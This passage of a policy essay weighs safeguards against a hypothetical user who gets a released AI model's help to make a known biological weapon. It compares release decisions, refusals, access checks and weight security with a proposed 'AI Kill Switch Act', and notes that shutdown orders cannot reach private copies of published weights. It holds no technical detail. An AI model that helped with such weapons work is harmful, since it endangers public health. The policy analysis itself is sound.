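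A different danger would change the results much more. Suppose a company releases a model, and a user with basic laboratory training gets its help to make a known biological weapon. The agents in the company's tests may have behaved perfectly, so better isolation and monitoring of those tests would not help. The most important safeguards would be the decision on whether to release the model, the model's refusals, the checks on who can use it and the security of its weights. A power to block the release could prevent the attack, but an incident report might come only after people had fallen ill.

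The AI Kill Switch Act fits this second case better. The model would be on sale and the misuse would happen outside a test, so the Act would require the company to be able to suspend the user's account. But someone would first have to notice what the user was doing, and a shutdown order wouldn't stop private copies of a model with published weights.
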